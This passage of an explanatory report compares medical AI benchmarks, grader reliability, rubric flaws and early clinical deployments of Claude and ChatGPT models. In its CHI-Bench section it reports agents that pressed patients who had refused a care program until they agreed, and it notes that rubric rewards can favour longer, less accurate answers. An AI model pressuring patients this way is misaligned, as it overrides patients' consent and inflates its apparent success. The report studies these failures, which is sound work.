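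ChatGPT for Clinicians' score of 59.0 is again not a rate of correct answers, and OpenAI made the test difficult on purpose. Before the release, doctors tested the product in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate.

### The two companies' tests compared

| | MedCalc-Bench | MedAgentBench | HealthBench and HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
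| What the model receives | A patient note and a question | An instruction and access to simulated records | A conversation that ends with a user's message |
| What it must produce | A number, score or date | A short answer or an order | A free-text reply |
| What grades it | A program with a reference answer | A program with reference answers and rules | A language model with physicians' criteria |
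| What counts as failure | An answer outside the tolerance | Any wrong or missing part | Nothing in particular; the reply loses points |
| Who built it | Khandekar and colleagues | Stanford researchers | OpenAI, with physicians |

The two approaches test different parts of a doctor's work, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. In the potassium task, for example, MedAgentBench checks the order the model places. HealthBench would check whether the model can explain the low result to the patient and name the symptoms that require urgent care.

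MedCalc-Bench and MedAgentBench don't test judgment or communication. The instructions specify what needs doing, and neither benchmark checks whether the model would have identified the problem unprompted or could justify its order to a colleague. HealthBench grades only the model's replies in a conversation, so the model doesn't search a record, place an order or deal with a failed connection. All its information about the patient comes from the conversation, and the grading doesn't measure whether a real patient would have understood the reply and followed the advice.

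HealthBench may also favor OpenAI's models because OpenAI built it. In its January announcement, OpenAI wrote that a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs, and that their feedback had "directly informed model training". This appears to be the same network that helped build HealthBench. OpenAI's models may therefore have learned these physicians' idea of a good reply, even if they never saw a test question. This training might have improved the models, since the physicians' views are presumably sound, but other companies' models did not receive it. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* also lists OpenAI's authorship of HealthBench as a caveat on a New York comparison that used the test.

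### Why the scores can't be ranked against each other

Anthropic's figures, 61.3% for calculation and 92.3% for record tasks, are shares of tasks done correctly, while a HealthBench score is an average share of points, with partial credit and penalties. Comparing Anthropic's figures with a HealthBench score of 67.2 therefore doesn't show which kind of task a model does best or worst.

Suppose each conversation has ten criteria, all positive and worth the same, and a model meets each one with a probability of 90%. Its replies would score 0.90 under HealthBench's rule. Under MedAgentBench's rule, where one mistake fails the task, the same replies would pass only 0.9^10, or 35%, of the conversations if the mistakes were independent.

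*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored the same replies in two ways. The Chinese test has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, and the researchers ran it on 11 leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria. Zheng and colleagues argue that such averages reward scattered partial correctness, since a reply can meet many minor criteria and still omit an essential safety check. They therefore also calculated a stricter score, which ignores the first nine criteria a reply meets and gives one point for each additional one, up to 21. They chose this threshold because physicians' own replies met about ten criteria on average. On the stricter score, the models got between 17.8% and 32.9%.

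Most of this drop comes from the scoring formula. A reply that meets 15 of the 30 criteria scores 50% under the ordinary rule and 6/21, or 29%, under the stricter one, so the scoring rule alone can change a score by about 20 points. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the replies lacked anything essential, especially as all 30 criteria count equally.

The highest realistic score also differs between the tests. It is about 68% on the original MedCalc-Bench, because of the faulty reference answers, and at least 98% on MedAgentBench. Nobody knows what an ideal doctor would score on HealthBench. Opus 4.5's 61.3% on MedCalc-Bench may therefore be closer to that test's limit than GPT-5's 67.2 is to HealthBench's.

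Comparing ranks instead of scores avoids the problem of scale, but ranks also change with the type of test. Warner and colleagues divided their suite into tasks with verifiable answers, including MedCalc-Bench, and open-ended tasks that language models grade, including HealthBench. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the verifiable tasks and eighth on the open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 rose from fifth to first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from fourth to sixth. One possible reason is that GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, graded most of the open-ended tasks, and grader models sometimes give higher scores to text that resembles their own. Another, at least as likely, is that calculating and explaining are different skills.

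### Does the grader agree with physicians?

HealthBench depends on a language model's ability to apply the criteria as a physician would. OpenAI tested this by having physicians judge the same replies and comparing their decisions with those of GPT-4.1. The measure was macro-F1, which is built from two quantities. For the decision "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" decisions that the physicians shared, and recall is the share of the physicians' "met" decisions that the grader also made. They combine as

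F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The averaging matters because the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.43, the average of 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met".

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. If its mistakes were equally common in both directions, it would have disagreed with the physicians on about one criterion in five. Physicians do no better with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that macro-F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the test's themes.

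Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to find out why physicians disagree. They analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others, since which physician was judging accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case and on chance.

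Missing information was the clearest identified cause of disagreement among physicians. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the conversation was complete but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Test makers could therefore reduce disagreement by writing fuller conversations, but not by much, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so it's unclear how often physicians would disagree with themselves.

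All these judgments concern the 34 Consensus criteria, which physicians had already validated. The grader might agree with physicians more often on the tens of thousands of other criteria, because many of those are more specific, or less often, because fewer physicians checked them.

Disagreement over single cases barely changes an average over 5,000 conversations if it goes in both directions, but a consistently strict or lenient grader shifts the whole average. When Inspect Evals graded with GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4.1, o3's score on the full test was 0.505 instead of 0.60, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on Hard rose from 0.02 to 0.205. These runs used only 250 conversations each, but the standard errors of about 0.02 are much too small to explain such differences. Inspect Evals also compared three small grader models, one of them from Anthropic, and found no significant difference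 in how well they agreed with physicians. Two graders can evidently be about equally accurate and still produce different scores, so a comparison between models needs to use the same grader.

### Faults in the criteria

Even a perfect grader will give a bad score if the criteria are bad. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), Dixit and Hosseini had five language models look for defects in the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional. A majority of the models flagged 55.9% of the criteria as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, and 11.3% as combining several requirements. In 89.1% of the conversations, a majority flagged the rubric for leaving out something the question called for. These rates are weak evidence, because the five models rarely agreed on which criteria were faulty and no physician checked their labels.

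Dixit and Hosseini's experiment on combined requirements is more convincing. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points to a reply that mentions at least one of three treatments. A reply that mentions only one gets all 6 points, but it would get 2 if each treatment had its own 2-point criterion. If the combined criterion instead requires all three treatments, a reply that mentions two gets nothing, though it would get 4 points under the separate criteria.

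The researchers split such criteria and had the same model grade the same replies again. On the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, depending on the replies and the grader, while splitting the "all of" criteria raised them by 19 points. A change in the grader's strictness would have moved both in the same direction, so the structure of the criteria must have caused the shift.

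Splitting every combined criterion across the whole test lowered six models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but their order stayed the same under two different graders. The original criteria may also be better. If any of three equivalent drugs would help the patient, naming one is a good answer, and splitting the criterion would penalize it. The experiment mainly shows that a lead of one or two points on HealthBench Professional, such as GPT-5.4's over Opus 4.7, is too small to mean much.

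### Errors that cost no points

A more serious weakness is that a rubric penalizes only the errors its writers thought of. In the warfarin example, suppose the reply advises against ibuprofen but recommends a dose of paracetamol ten times too high. The man could suffer severe liver damage, but the reply would still score 0.70 because none of the three criteria mentions the dose.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers started with replies by o3, including its answers to 500 HealthBench questions. Two models decided which of 13 types of medical error could apply to each reply, and another model inserted a single error and left the rest unchanged. The errors included wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. A program and a further model checked the result. A grader then scored the original and altered replies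 with the benchmark's own rubric.

Two clinical reviewers, from a group of twelve that included doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, assessed each of 117 altered replies. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed in only 69.2% of cases, but most disagreements concerned errors such as overconfidence, which may do harm without changing the treatment.

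The most common result was a tie, meaning that the error made no difference to the score. Farrow and colleagues summarize the comparisons as

AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + half the share of ties

A value of 1 means the rubric always scores the original higher than the altered version, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. HealthBench reached 0.599, so the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than the altered version. HealthBench Professional was close to chance, probably because it has so few criteria per conversation. The original won most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected least often, although the clinicians strongly agreed that these could change a patient's care. With two other graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, ties were also the most common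 result on HealthBench.

The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and real mistakes may be of different kinds. They also didn't verify that o3's original replies were free of errors. Neither limitation explains why an inserted dosing error so often left the score unchanged.

This matters for training as well as testing, because developers can use rubric scores as rewards. Farrow and colleagues cite work showing that models trained this way can give more complete but less factually accurate answers. Because 39% of HealthBench's criteria reward completeness, a longer reply has more chances to earn points, and false statements in the extra text may not lower the score.

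In addition to the rubric score, OpenAI reports how often its models make inaccurate statements on HealthBench Hard. The rate was 12.9% for o3, 3.6% for GPT-5 main and 1.6% for GPT-5 thinking. GPT-5 main made far fewer inaccurate statements than o3, even though o3 had the higher rubric score on the same conversations (31.6 against 25.5).

### The case for rubrics

Despite these faults, rubrics are probably the best available way to grade free-text medical answers on a large scale. A creatinine clearance can be checked against an exact reference answer, but advice to a frightened patient cannot, so a benchmark made only of verifiable tasks would leave such advice untested. Reference answers can also be wrong, as many in the original MedCalc-Bench are. A doctor who disagrees with a HealthBench criterion can at least read it and see how many points it carries.

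Physicians could grade every reply themselves, but this would be slow and expensive, and they would still disagree. On MedHELM, the Stanford suite, a panel of language models agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with each other. Gumus reports intraclass correlations of 0.47 for the panel and 0.43 for the clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both values are modest, but they suggest that the difficulty comes mostly from judging medical answers rather than from using a machine to do it.

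Grader models are also fairly consistent when the criterion is clear. Dixit and Hosseini found that different models largely agreed on whether a reply met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but barely agreed on which criteria were faulty. Models evidently find it much easier to apply a rule a physician has written than to judge quality without one, which is the main reason to have physicians write the rubrics.

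Direct comparisons by physicians agree with the rubric scores. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to health questions with unlimited time and web access, and a separate panel compared these with models' replies. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and older models. It also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for missing context. OpenAI was studying its own product, but people judged the replies, so the result doesn't depend on a grader model or a fixed list of criteria.

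More specific criteria can help catch some of the undetected errors. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics listing specific facts to check distinguished the correct answers from the false ones better than general rubrics did. When they removed the fact-checking criteria from the most specific rubrics, the AUROC on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. No physician can list every possible mistake in advance, so the researchers also tried checking each claim in a reply against search results. In 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, this method selected the planted error for checking 88.7% of the time and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those cases, or about 78% overall. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original replies, which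 is too many for a clinician to review unless many of them were real errors.

A program can detect some errors without a language model. In Gumus's test, agents search the medical literature and summarize the evidence on a treatment. A program compares the sources an agent cites with those it retrieved, and deducts 6 points for an invented or unretrieved source, more than the agent can earn for getting both the direction and the size of the effect right. A grader model judges the remaining criteria, such as whether the agent's wording fits the certainty of the evidence. Gumus drafted the criteria alone, and physicians are still reviewing them. Even so, the same approach would suit a hospital's own tests of Claude or ChatGPT. A program could check doses, patient identities and citations, and physicians could write criteria for the parts of an answer that have no single correct form.

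## Longer clinical and administrative tasks

An agent can finish most MedAgentBench tasks in a few steps, and a HealthBench conversation ends with a single reply. Much of the work in a hospital or an insurance company takes longer. A specialist who advises on another doctor's patient may read years of records before ordering tests and writing a plan, and a prior authorization request can pass through several people before anyone decides it. In 2026, several groups built benchmarks from full-length tasks like these. Models complete far fewer of them, and a model's score on short tasks doesn't reliably predict its score on these longer ones.

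### PhysicianBench

Liu and colleagues released PhysicianBench in May 2026. Its 100 tasks cover 21 specialties and are based on electronic consultations, in which a specialist studies a patient's record and answers a primary care doctor's written question. The records come from real Stanford patients, with invented names and altered dates and values, and they include doctors' notes, which MedAgentBench leaves out. Eleven clinicians reviewed the tasks.

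The agent has nine tools for searching the record, four for creating orders, appointments and messages, and one for saving a written document. A task takes about 27 tool calls on average.

The researchers divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, or about seven per task. A program checks for orders by searching the record after the agent has finished, so mentioning an order in a note isn't enough. If the task involves a clinical score, a program calculates the correct value from the record and compares it with the agent's. A language model grades the reasoning and the written plan against a rubric. The agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

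GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% in all three runs, the best results of the 12 models tested. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32% on a single attempt and Opus 4.7 completed 29%, a difference that could easily be chance, and both completed 18% in all three runs. If GPT-5.5 had a 46% chance of completing each task, it would have completed only about 10% of them in all three runs. It evidently does some tasks dependably, but it failed about 43% of them in every run.

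Liu and colleagues did not test Opus 4.5. Its immediate successor scored 32%, so a much higher score for Opus 4.5 would be surprising.

### A case that went wrong

Liu and colleagues describe one run by Opus 4.6 in detail. The patient is a 69-year-old woman who takes hydrocortisone for secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which healthy adrenal glands make too little cortisol because they no longer receive the signal to make it. Her glands still make aldosterone, a hormone that helps control salt and blood pressure. She has written to her doctor about fatigue, a fast heartbeat and unstable blood pressure. The agent has to judge whether her dose is adequate, refer her to a cardiologist and write a plan.

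Opus 4.6 found the relevant diagnoses, drugs and lab results. But it took the patient's high level of renin, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure, as evidence of primary disease, in which the adrenal glands themselves fail, so it recommended fludrocortisone, a substitute for aldosterone. She did not need the drug, which could have raised her blood pressure and lowered her potassium. The agent also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but never ordered one. Liu and colleagues report that it passed two of the six checkpoints.

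Liu and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often, they left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. In most failed orders, as with the missing referral, the agent wrote the right action in its note but did not place the order. Opus 4.6 also sometimes contradicted the record, for example by stating that a patient was not taking a type of acid-reducing drug that the record listed. GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task, compared with about 25 for Opus 4.6, and the researchers suggest that this more thorough search kept GPT-5.5 closer to the facts.

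The agents did not fail clinical reasoning checkpoints unusually often, although Liu and colleagues call reasoning the main bottleneck. Reasoning accounted for about half of all failed checkpoints, but *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) reports that it also accounted for 356 of the 670 checkpoints overall. The collaboration later ran newer models on PhysicianBench. The ten leading models had median failure rates of 17.4% for placing orders, 14.6% for documentation, 12.8% for reasoning and 4.9% for finding data. This is fairly encouraging for hospitals, because a simple program could catch many missing orders by comparing the orders an agent mentions in its note with those in the record.

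### How errors compound

Part of the drop from short tasks to long ones is arithmetic. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 92.3% of the time, which was Opus 4.5's score on MedAgentBench, and that a piece of work has seven steps, about the number of checkpoints in a PhysicianBench task. If the steps are independent, the chance that all seven succeed is

0.923^7 = 0.57

so the agent would complete 57% of such work without a mistake. With 27 steps, the figure would be 11%.

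This estimate assumes that errors are independent, and the true completion rate could be higher or lower if they are not. If the errors all fell in the same difficult cases, the agent would complete 92.3% of cases. If every error fell in a different case, it would complete 1 − 7 × 0.077, or 46%. The completion rate for any seven steps with an average success rate of 92.3% must fall between these limits, even if some steps are harder than others.

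The steps in long tasks also differ in difficulty from the short tasks, so the 92.3% may not apply to them. Looking up a potassium level is easier than working out why a patient's adrenal glands have stopped making cortisol. Three models have scores on both benchmarks. Their MedAgentBench scores come from Actava AI's tests, described earlier, and the middle column shows the result each score implies for seven independent steps.

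| Model | MedAgentBench | Prediction for seven steps | PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 53% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46% | 46.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 31% | 17.0% |

The prediction is almost exactly right for GPT-5.5, but the other two results suggest this is a coincidence. Gemini has the highest score on short tasks and by far the lowest on long ones. Different scaffolds may explain some of the gap, but Gemini also did badly on long administrative tasks in Google's own scaffold. A hospital that chose a model by its MedAgentBench score could therefore end up with one that does badly on long tasks.

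*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested shorter sessions, simulating 324 of them from real hospital records. In each session, a doctor makes four requests, and the assistant has to search the record, question a simulated patient, or both. Opus 4.7 met the passing standard on 67.7% of the English requests and on all four in 23.5% of sessions, close to the 21% (0.677^4) expected if success on each request were independent of the others. Under a stricter standard, it passed 52.5% of requests and 8.0% of sessions, compared with an expected 7.6%.

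However, the requests varied in difficulty. The models met an average of 82.6% of rubric items on simple lookups but only 47.5% when they had to combine several sources. When steps vary in difficulty, completing every step without error is less likely than the average suggests, so errors must have clustered somewhat to offset this. Du and colleagues also found that scores were 26 points lower on requests that involved questioning the patient, which none of the tests Anthropic cited includes.

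### CHI-Bench and insurance paperwork

Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, test agents on the kind of administrative work that Anthropic emphasized at its launch. Their benchmark, also written CHI-Bench, has 75 tasks in three groups of 25:

- **Prior authorization:** the agent works for a clinic. It checks the patient's coverage, gathers evidence, submits the request and responds to the insurer's questions.
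- **Utilization review:** the agent works for the insurer and decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. It reviews the request as a nurse, passes difficult cases to the physician stage, records a decision and writes the letter.
- **Care management:** the agent acts as a nurse who contacts a high-risk patient, assesses their needs and writes a care plan.

The simulation has 20 healthcare applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents containing medical policies, insurance rules and procedures. The researchers developed the handbook with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine. The patients are synthetic. A person needs 21 steps on average to finish a task. The agent can't undo a step after it has submitted a case or passed it on.

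An agent must pass two checks to complete a task. First, a program examines the final state of the simulated applications and the log of the agent's actions to determine, for example, whether the agent took the required steps and reached the right decision. A language model then grades the letters, notes and conversations against a rubric, voting three times on each criterion. The researchers also calculate a partial score, but only to diagnose failures.

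| Model | Prior authorization | Utilization review | Care management | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 41.3% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.0% | 17.3% | 32.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 32.0% | 1.3% | 20.9% |

Opus 4.6 had the best overall score among the 30 combinations of model and scaffold, but its margin of error is nearly 9 points, so its lead over GPT-5.5 may not be real. The size of the lead also depends on the judge, which was another Claude model, Opus 4.7. With GLM-5.2 as the judge instead, Opus 4.6 fell to 21.8% while GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%.

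Utilization review is closest to Anthropic's prior authorization template. Opus 4.6 was fairly consistent on these tasks, passing 40% of them in all three runs. But CHI-Bench requires the agent to finish each case alone, while Anthropic's template includes a human reviewer. A score of 41.3% is too low for unsupervised work, but a model with that score could still be a useful assistant.

Chen, Metelski and colleagues also tested two harder arrangements. In one, a GPT-5.5 agent for the clinic interacted with a GPT-5.5 agent for the insurer on 23 prior authorization tasks. The clinic's agent had completed 30.4% of these on its own, but the pair completed none, mostly because the insurer's agent never finished the physician's decision. In the other, the agent received all 25 tasks of a group in one session, and the average success rate fell to about 4%. The agents opened many cases at once and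 finished few. A hospital can avoid this by starting a new session for each case.

The researchers used a language model to sort 5,886 failed runs by cause. Errors of medical judgment or protocol accounted for 35.4%, and in another 23.3% the agent left out a required final action. Hallucination accounted for only 0.8%. Doing better on tests of factual honesty, such as those Anthropic cited, would therefore do little by itself to raise these scores.

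One especially worrying kind of failure occurred in 337 runs, or 5.7% of the failures. A patient refused to join a care program, and the agent kept describing it in new ways until the patient said yes. If a real clinic counted completed enrollments, this behavior would make the agent look productive.

### The same kind of work on a screen

CHI-Bench gives agents direct software access to its applications, but many real insurance portals are websites made for people. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a simulated health record, two insurers' portals and a fax system on screen. Its 135 tasks cover prior authorization, appeals against denied claims, and orders for medical equipment. The best agent, which used Opus 4.6, completed 36.3% of the tasks. An agent using GPT-5.4 passed 82.8% of subtasks, the highest share in the study, but completed only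 26.7% of whole tasks.

Scores depended heavily on the setup. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a page that tracks scores on the test, lists Opus 4.6 at 14.8% when it worked from screenshots in the researchers' standard scaffold, and at 51.9% when it received a structured text description of the screen. Prompts written for the specific task raised some agents above 90%. A hospital that handles the same few forms every day may gain more from writing such prompts than from waiting for a better model. Anthropic later ran its own version of the test and reported 51.9% for Opus 4.8, but warned that the result isn't directly comparable with the published ones.

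### Scores of current models

*InclusionMed*, published in November 2026, provides the most recent comparison. The collaboration used a language model to help screen 388 medical benchmarks for whether they were relevant to healthcare, trustworthy, available, novel, up to date, and able to distinguish between models. The researchers then ran the same eight models on each of the eight remaining benchmarks to see whether scores still differed between models.

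They dropped a benchmark if its three highest scores were all at least 85, which removed three tests of medical knowledge. They also dropped any benchmark on which the standard deviation of the eight models' scores was 4 points or less, which removed HealthBench. The eight models ranged from GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest available, to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. A test on which such different models score about the same is little help in choosing between them, even if none of them is near the maximum.

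That left HealthBench Professional, PhysicianBench, CHI-Bench and a set of 22 computing tasks from medical research. The collaboration added a private test of 312 difficult diagnoses and averaged the five scores into an index. Neither of the medical benchmarks in Anthropic's launch chart is in the final set, and Opus 4.5 is not among the 22 models tested. These are the results for the five models with the highest index:

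| Model | Index | PhysicianBench | CHI-Bench | HealthBench Professional, calculation items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.1 | 59 | 25.3 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 61 | 22.2 | 48.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48.9 | 62 | 25.3 | 51.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 46 | 16.0 | 56.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.5 | 40 | 14.2 | 51.8 |

The index means little because it averages shares of completed tasks with shares of rubric points, so the separate scores are more informative. On PhysicianBench, the best result rose from 46% in May to 62% in November. Each model attempted each task only once, so the margin of error is nearly 10 points. The top three models are therefore effectively tied, but the improvement since May is probably real. The Claude models improved most clearly, from about 30% to just over 60%.

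CHI-Bench shows no such progress. Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon completed about 25% of its tasks, slightly less than Opus 4.6 did in May. This may be because long administrative work is especially hard for language models, or because some of the tasks or rubrics are faulty, as many reference answers in MedCalc-Bench were. Chen, Metelski and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strong human baseline for all the tasks, so nobody knows what score an experienced insurance nurse would get.

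The last column of the table covers medical calculation, the skill MedCalc-Bench tests. The collaboration sorted the HealthBench Professional conversations into six kinds of expertise, and the ten leading models had their lowest median score, 47.0, on calculation. Their median was 48.8 on safety and ethics and 69.1 on patient communication, the highest of the six.

The result fits the earlier evidence that calculation remains a weak point, but it rests on only 34 conversations, which are all the calculation tasks in the five benchmarks. If scores vary between conversations as much as they did in the UK government's version of HealthBench, a model's average over 34 conversations has a margin of error of about 10 points. The scores also can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 61.3% on MedCalc-Bench, because they are shares of rubric points and the models apparently answered without running code.

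### Why the scores are low and what partial work is worth

A PhysicianBench task is passed only if every checkpoint in it is passed, so a few small mistakes can cause many tasks to fail. The failure rates in *InclusionMed* imply that Fable 5.1 missed 62 of the 670 checkpoints, so it passed 91% of the checkpoints but only 62% of the tasks. Its 38 failed tasks had an average of between one and two missed checkpoints each. If the misses had been spread at random, it would have completed only about 52% of the tasks.

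The strict rule only partly explains the low scores. *ClinEnv*, the simulation of hospital stays mentioned earlier, gives partial credit, for instance when a model picks a different drug from the right class, but the best of seven models scored only 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the models did much better at naming the diagnoses (0.51) than at choosing treatments and other actions (0.17). The test treats what the patient's doctors did as correct, so it penalizes some reasonable alternatives, but these probably don't account for the whole gap.

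For a supervising clinician, a task that an agent has nearly completed can still save time. Suppose the task takes a clinician time T alone, checking the agent's work takes time C, and the agent gets everything right with probability p. If the clinician notices every failure and starts again from scratch, the expected time is C + (1 − p)T. The agent saves time only if

C < p × T

With Fable 5.1's scores, checking would have to take less than 62% of the usual time for a PhysicianBench task, and less than 25% for a CHI-Bench task, to save time. If the clinician can repair the agent's work in a quarter of the usual time, these limits rise to about 90% for PhysicianBench and 81% for CHI-Bench.

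The calculation assumes that the clinician finds every mistake, but some kinds are harder to find than others. A doctor can add a missing blood test to a good plan in seconds. In the adrenal case, though, the plan was coherent and named a real drug, so a doctor would have had to check the record to discover that it addressed the wrong disease. A missing referral order is also easy to overlook when the note says that the patient needs the referral.

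A clinician can take time to correct a draft plan, but in CHI-Bench nobody can edit a request after the agent submits it, and the same is often true in real insurance work. An agent that prepares prior authorizations should therefore stop before submission and let a person check and send the request.

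## Evidence from clinics and patients

A benchmark measures a model working alone on prewritten tasks. In a clinic, the model's answer reaches the patient through local software, local rules and a busy person, any of which can keep a good answer from helping or a bad one from doing harm.

The potassium task in MedAgentBench gives the agent the dosing rule, the drug code and the test code. In a real hospital, a nurse might type only "K is low, please replace". The hospital may use a different rule for patients with kidney disease, and the latest result may be in a scanned letter from another clinic. The doctor who signs the order may miss a wrong dose, or may dismiss a correct one because the last five suggestions were useless.

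A study's result also depends on what it measures. Saving staff time doesn't necessarily reduce errors, and reducing errors may not visibly improve patients' health, because many patients would have recovered anyway. Good advice can also be expensive. Xi (2026) reports in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. A rubric that rewards completeness might well score those recommendations highly.

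### Claude at Banner Health

Banner Health, a nonprofit system with 33 hospitals in the western United States, is one of the customers in Anthropic's launch announcement. Banner's internal platform, BannerWise, is available to more than 55,000 employees, according to Anthropic's *Banner Health battles physician burnout with Claude-powered AI platform*. That is Banner's whole workforce, and Anthropic doesn't say how many use it. BannerWise runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Banner's experience provides little evidence about Opus 4.5.

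The main medical use is preparing charts for cancer specialists. A new patient can arrive with 100 to 300 pages of records, which BannerWise condenses into a history of the illness. The cancer pilot has processed more than 1,400 notes since June 2025. If Anthropic wrote the page around the time of the launch, the pilot has averaged about 200 notes a month in a system that serves 3.5 million people.

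Anthropic reports that 85% of respondents to a survey of BannerWise users noticed significant time savings, along with more accurate work. It doesn't give the number of respondents, the response rate or the wording of the question. There was also no comparison group. People who like a tool are more likely to keep using it and to answer a survey about it. If 40% of users had answered and none of the others had saved time, the true share would be 34%. The figure also isn't specific to doctors or to charts, because staff use BannerWise for many other jobs, including writing and software development.

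A better measure available to Banner was the share of documentation its cancer specialists did between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. That share was 20% before the project, and measuring it again would show whether the tool had reduced their after-hours documentation. Anthropic's page gives only the earlier figure. Banner has also set a target of halving clinicians' administrative work by the end of 2029.

Other customer stories are also weak evidence because they rely on company-reported figures about speed. Anthropic reports that Elation Health, which makes record software for primary care, cut the median "time to first insight" in chart review by 61% with Claude. This measures how soon the first useful item appears, which may have little to do with how long the whole review takes. Anthropic also reports that Carta Healthcare cut clinical data processing time by 66% with Claude.

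News coverage doesn't mention any controlled or peer-reviewed study of Claude in a health system, and Anthropic's customer pages don't cite one. Such a study may exist in the medical journals, especially on a narrow subject such as prior authorization.

The peer-reviewed paper *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant based on a different model, Qwen3-235B, at a European university hospital. Over five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information or draft documents. The study measured use, not errors or patients' health. Users gave less feedback once the assistant became routine, so a hospital can't rely on voluntary reports to find out when such a tool goes wrong.

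### Time saved by AI scribes

The best controlled evidence on paperwork comes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *Anthropic's health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions* (Deans, 2026) describes a randomized trial of two scribes with 238 outpatient physicians. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual practice, and the other made no statistically significant difference. A doctor who spends an hour a day on notes would save less than six minutes of it with the first scribe.

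Xi (2026) adds in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that both tools somewhat improved measures of burnout but kept producing clinically significant inaccuracies. Doctors can evidently feel less burdened by a tool that saves them little or no measurable time, which is another reason to be cautious about Banner's survey.

Deans also points out that time saved on notes doesn't automatically lead to shorter waits or more appointments. A hospital that wants better access to care has to check whether its schedule changed.

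Deans was reporting on a November 2026 talk by Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, who said hospitals should use AI to reduce administrative work now. Speaking for himself rather than about Anthropic's plans, he said "the gap from that to taking autonomous action has several steps", such as checking that the system has enough reliable information. He expected the first autonomous tasks to be low-risk.

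### The Penda Health study

The evidence for OpenAI's models is much stronger. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied an assistant called AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis, and cited the study at its healthcare launch. Patients at Penda mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but no medical degree.

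AI Consult uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each time a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model checks the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can ignore the advice.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. After some staff had left, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Its headline count is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

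| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March, with coaching | Visits per error avoided, from March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 18.1 |
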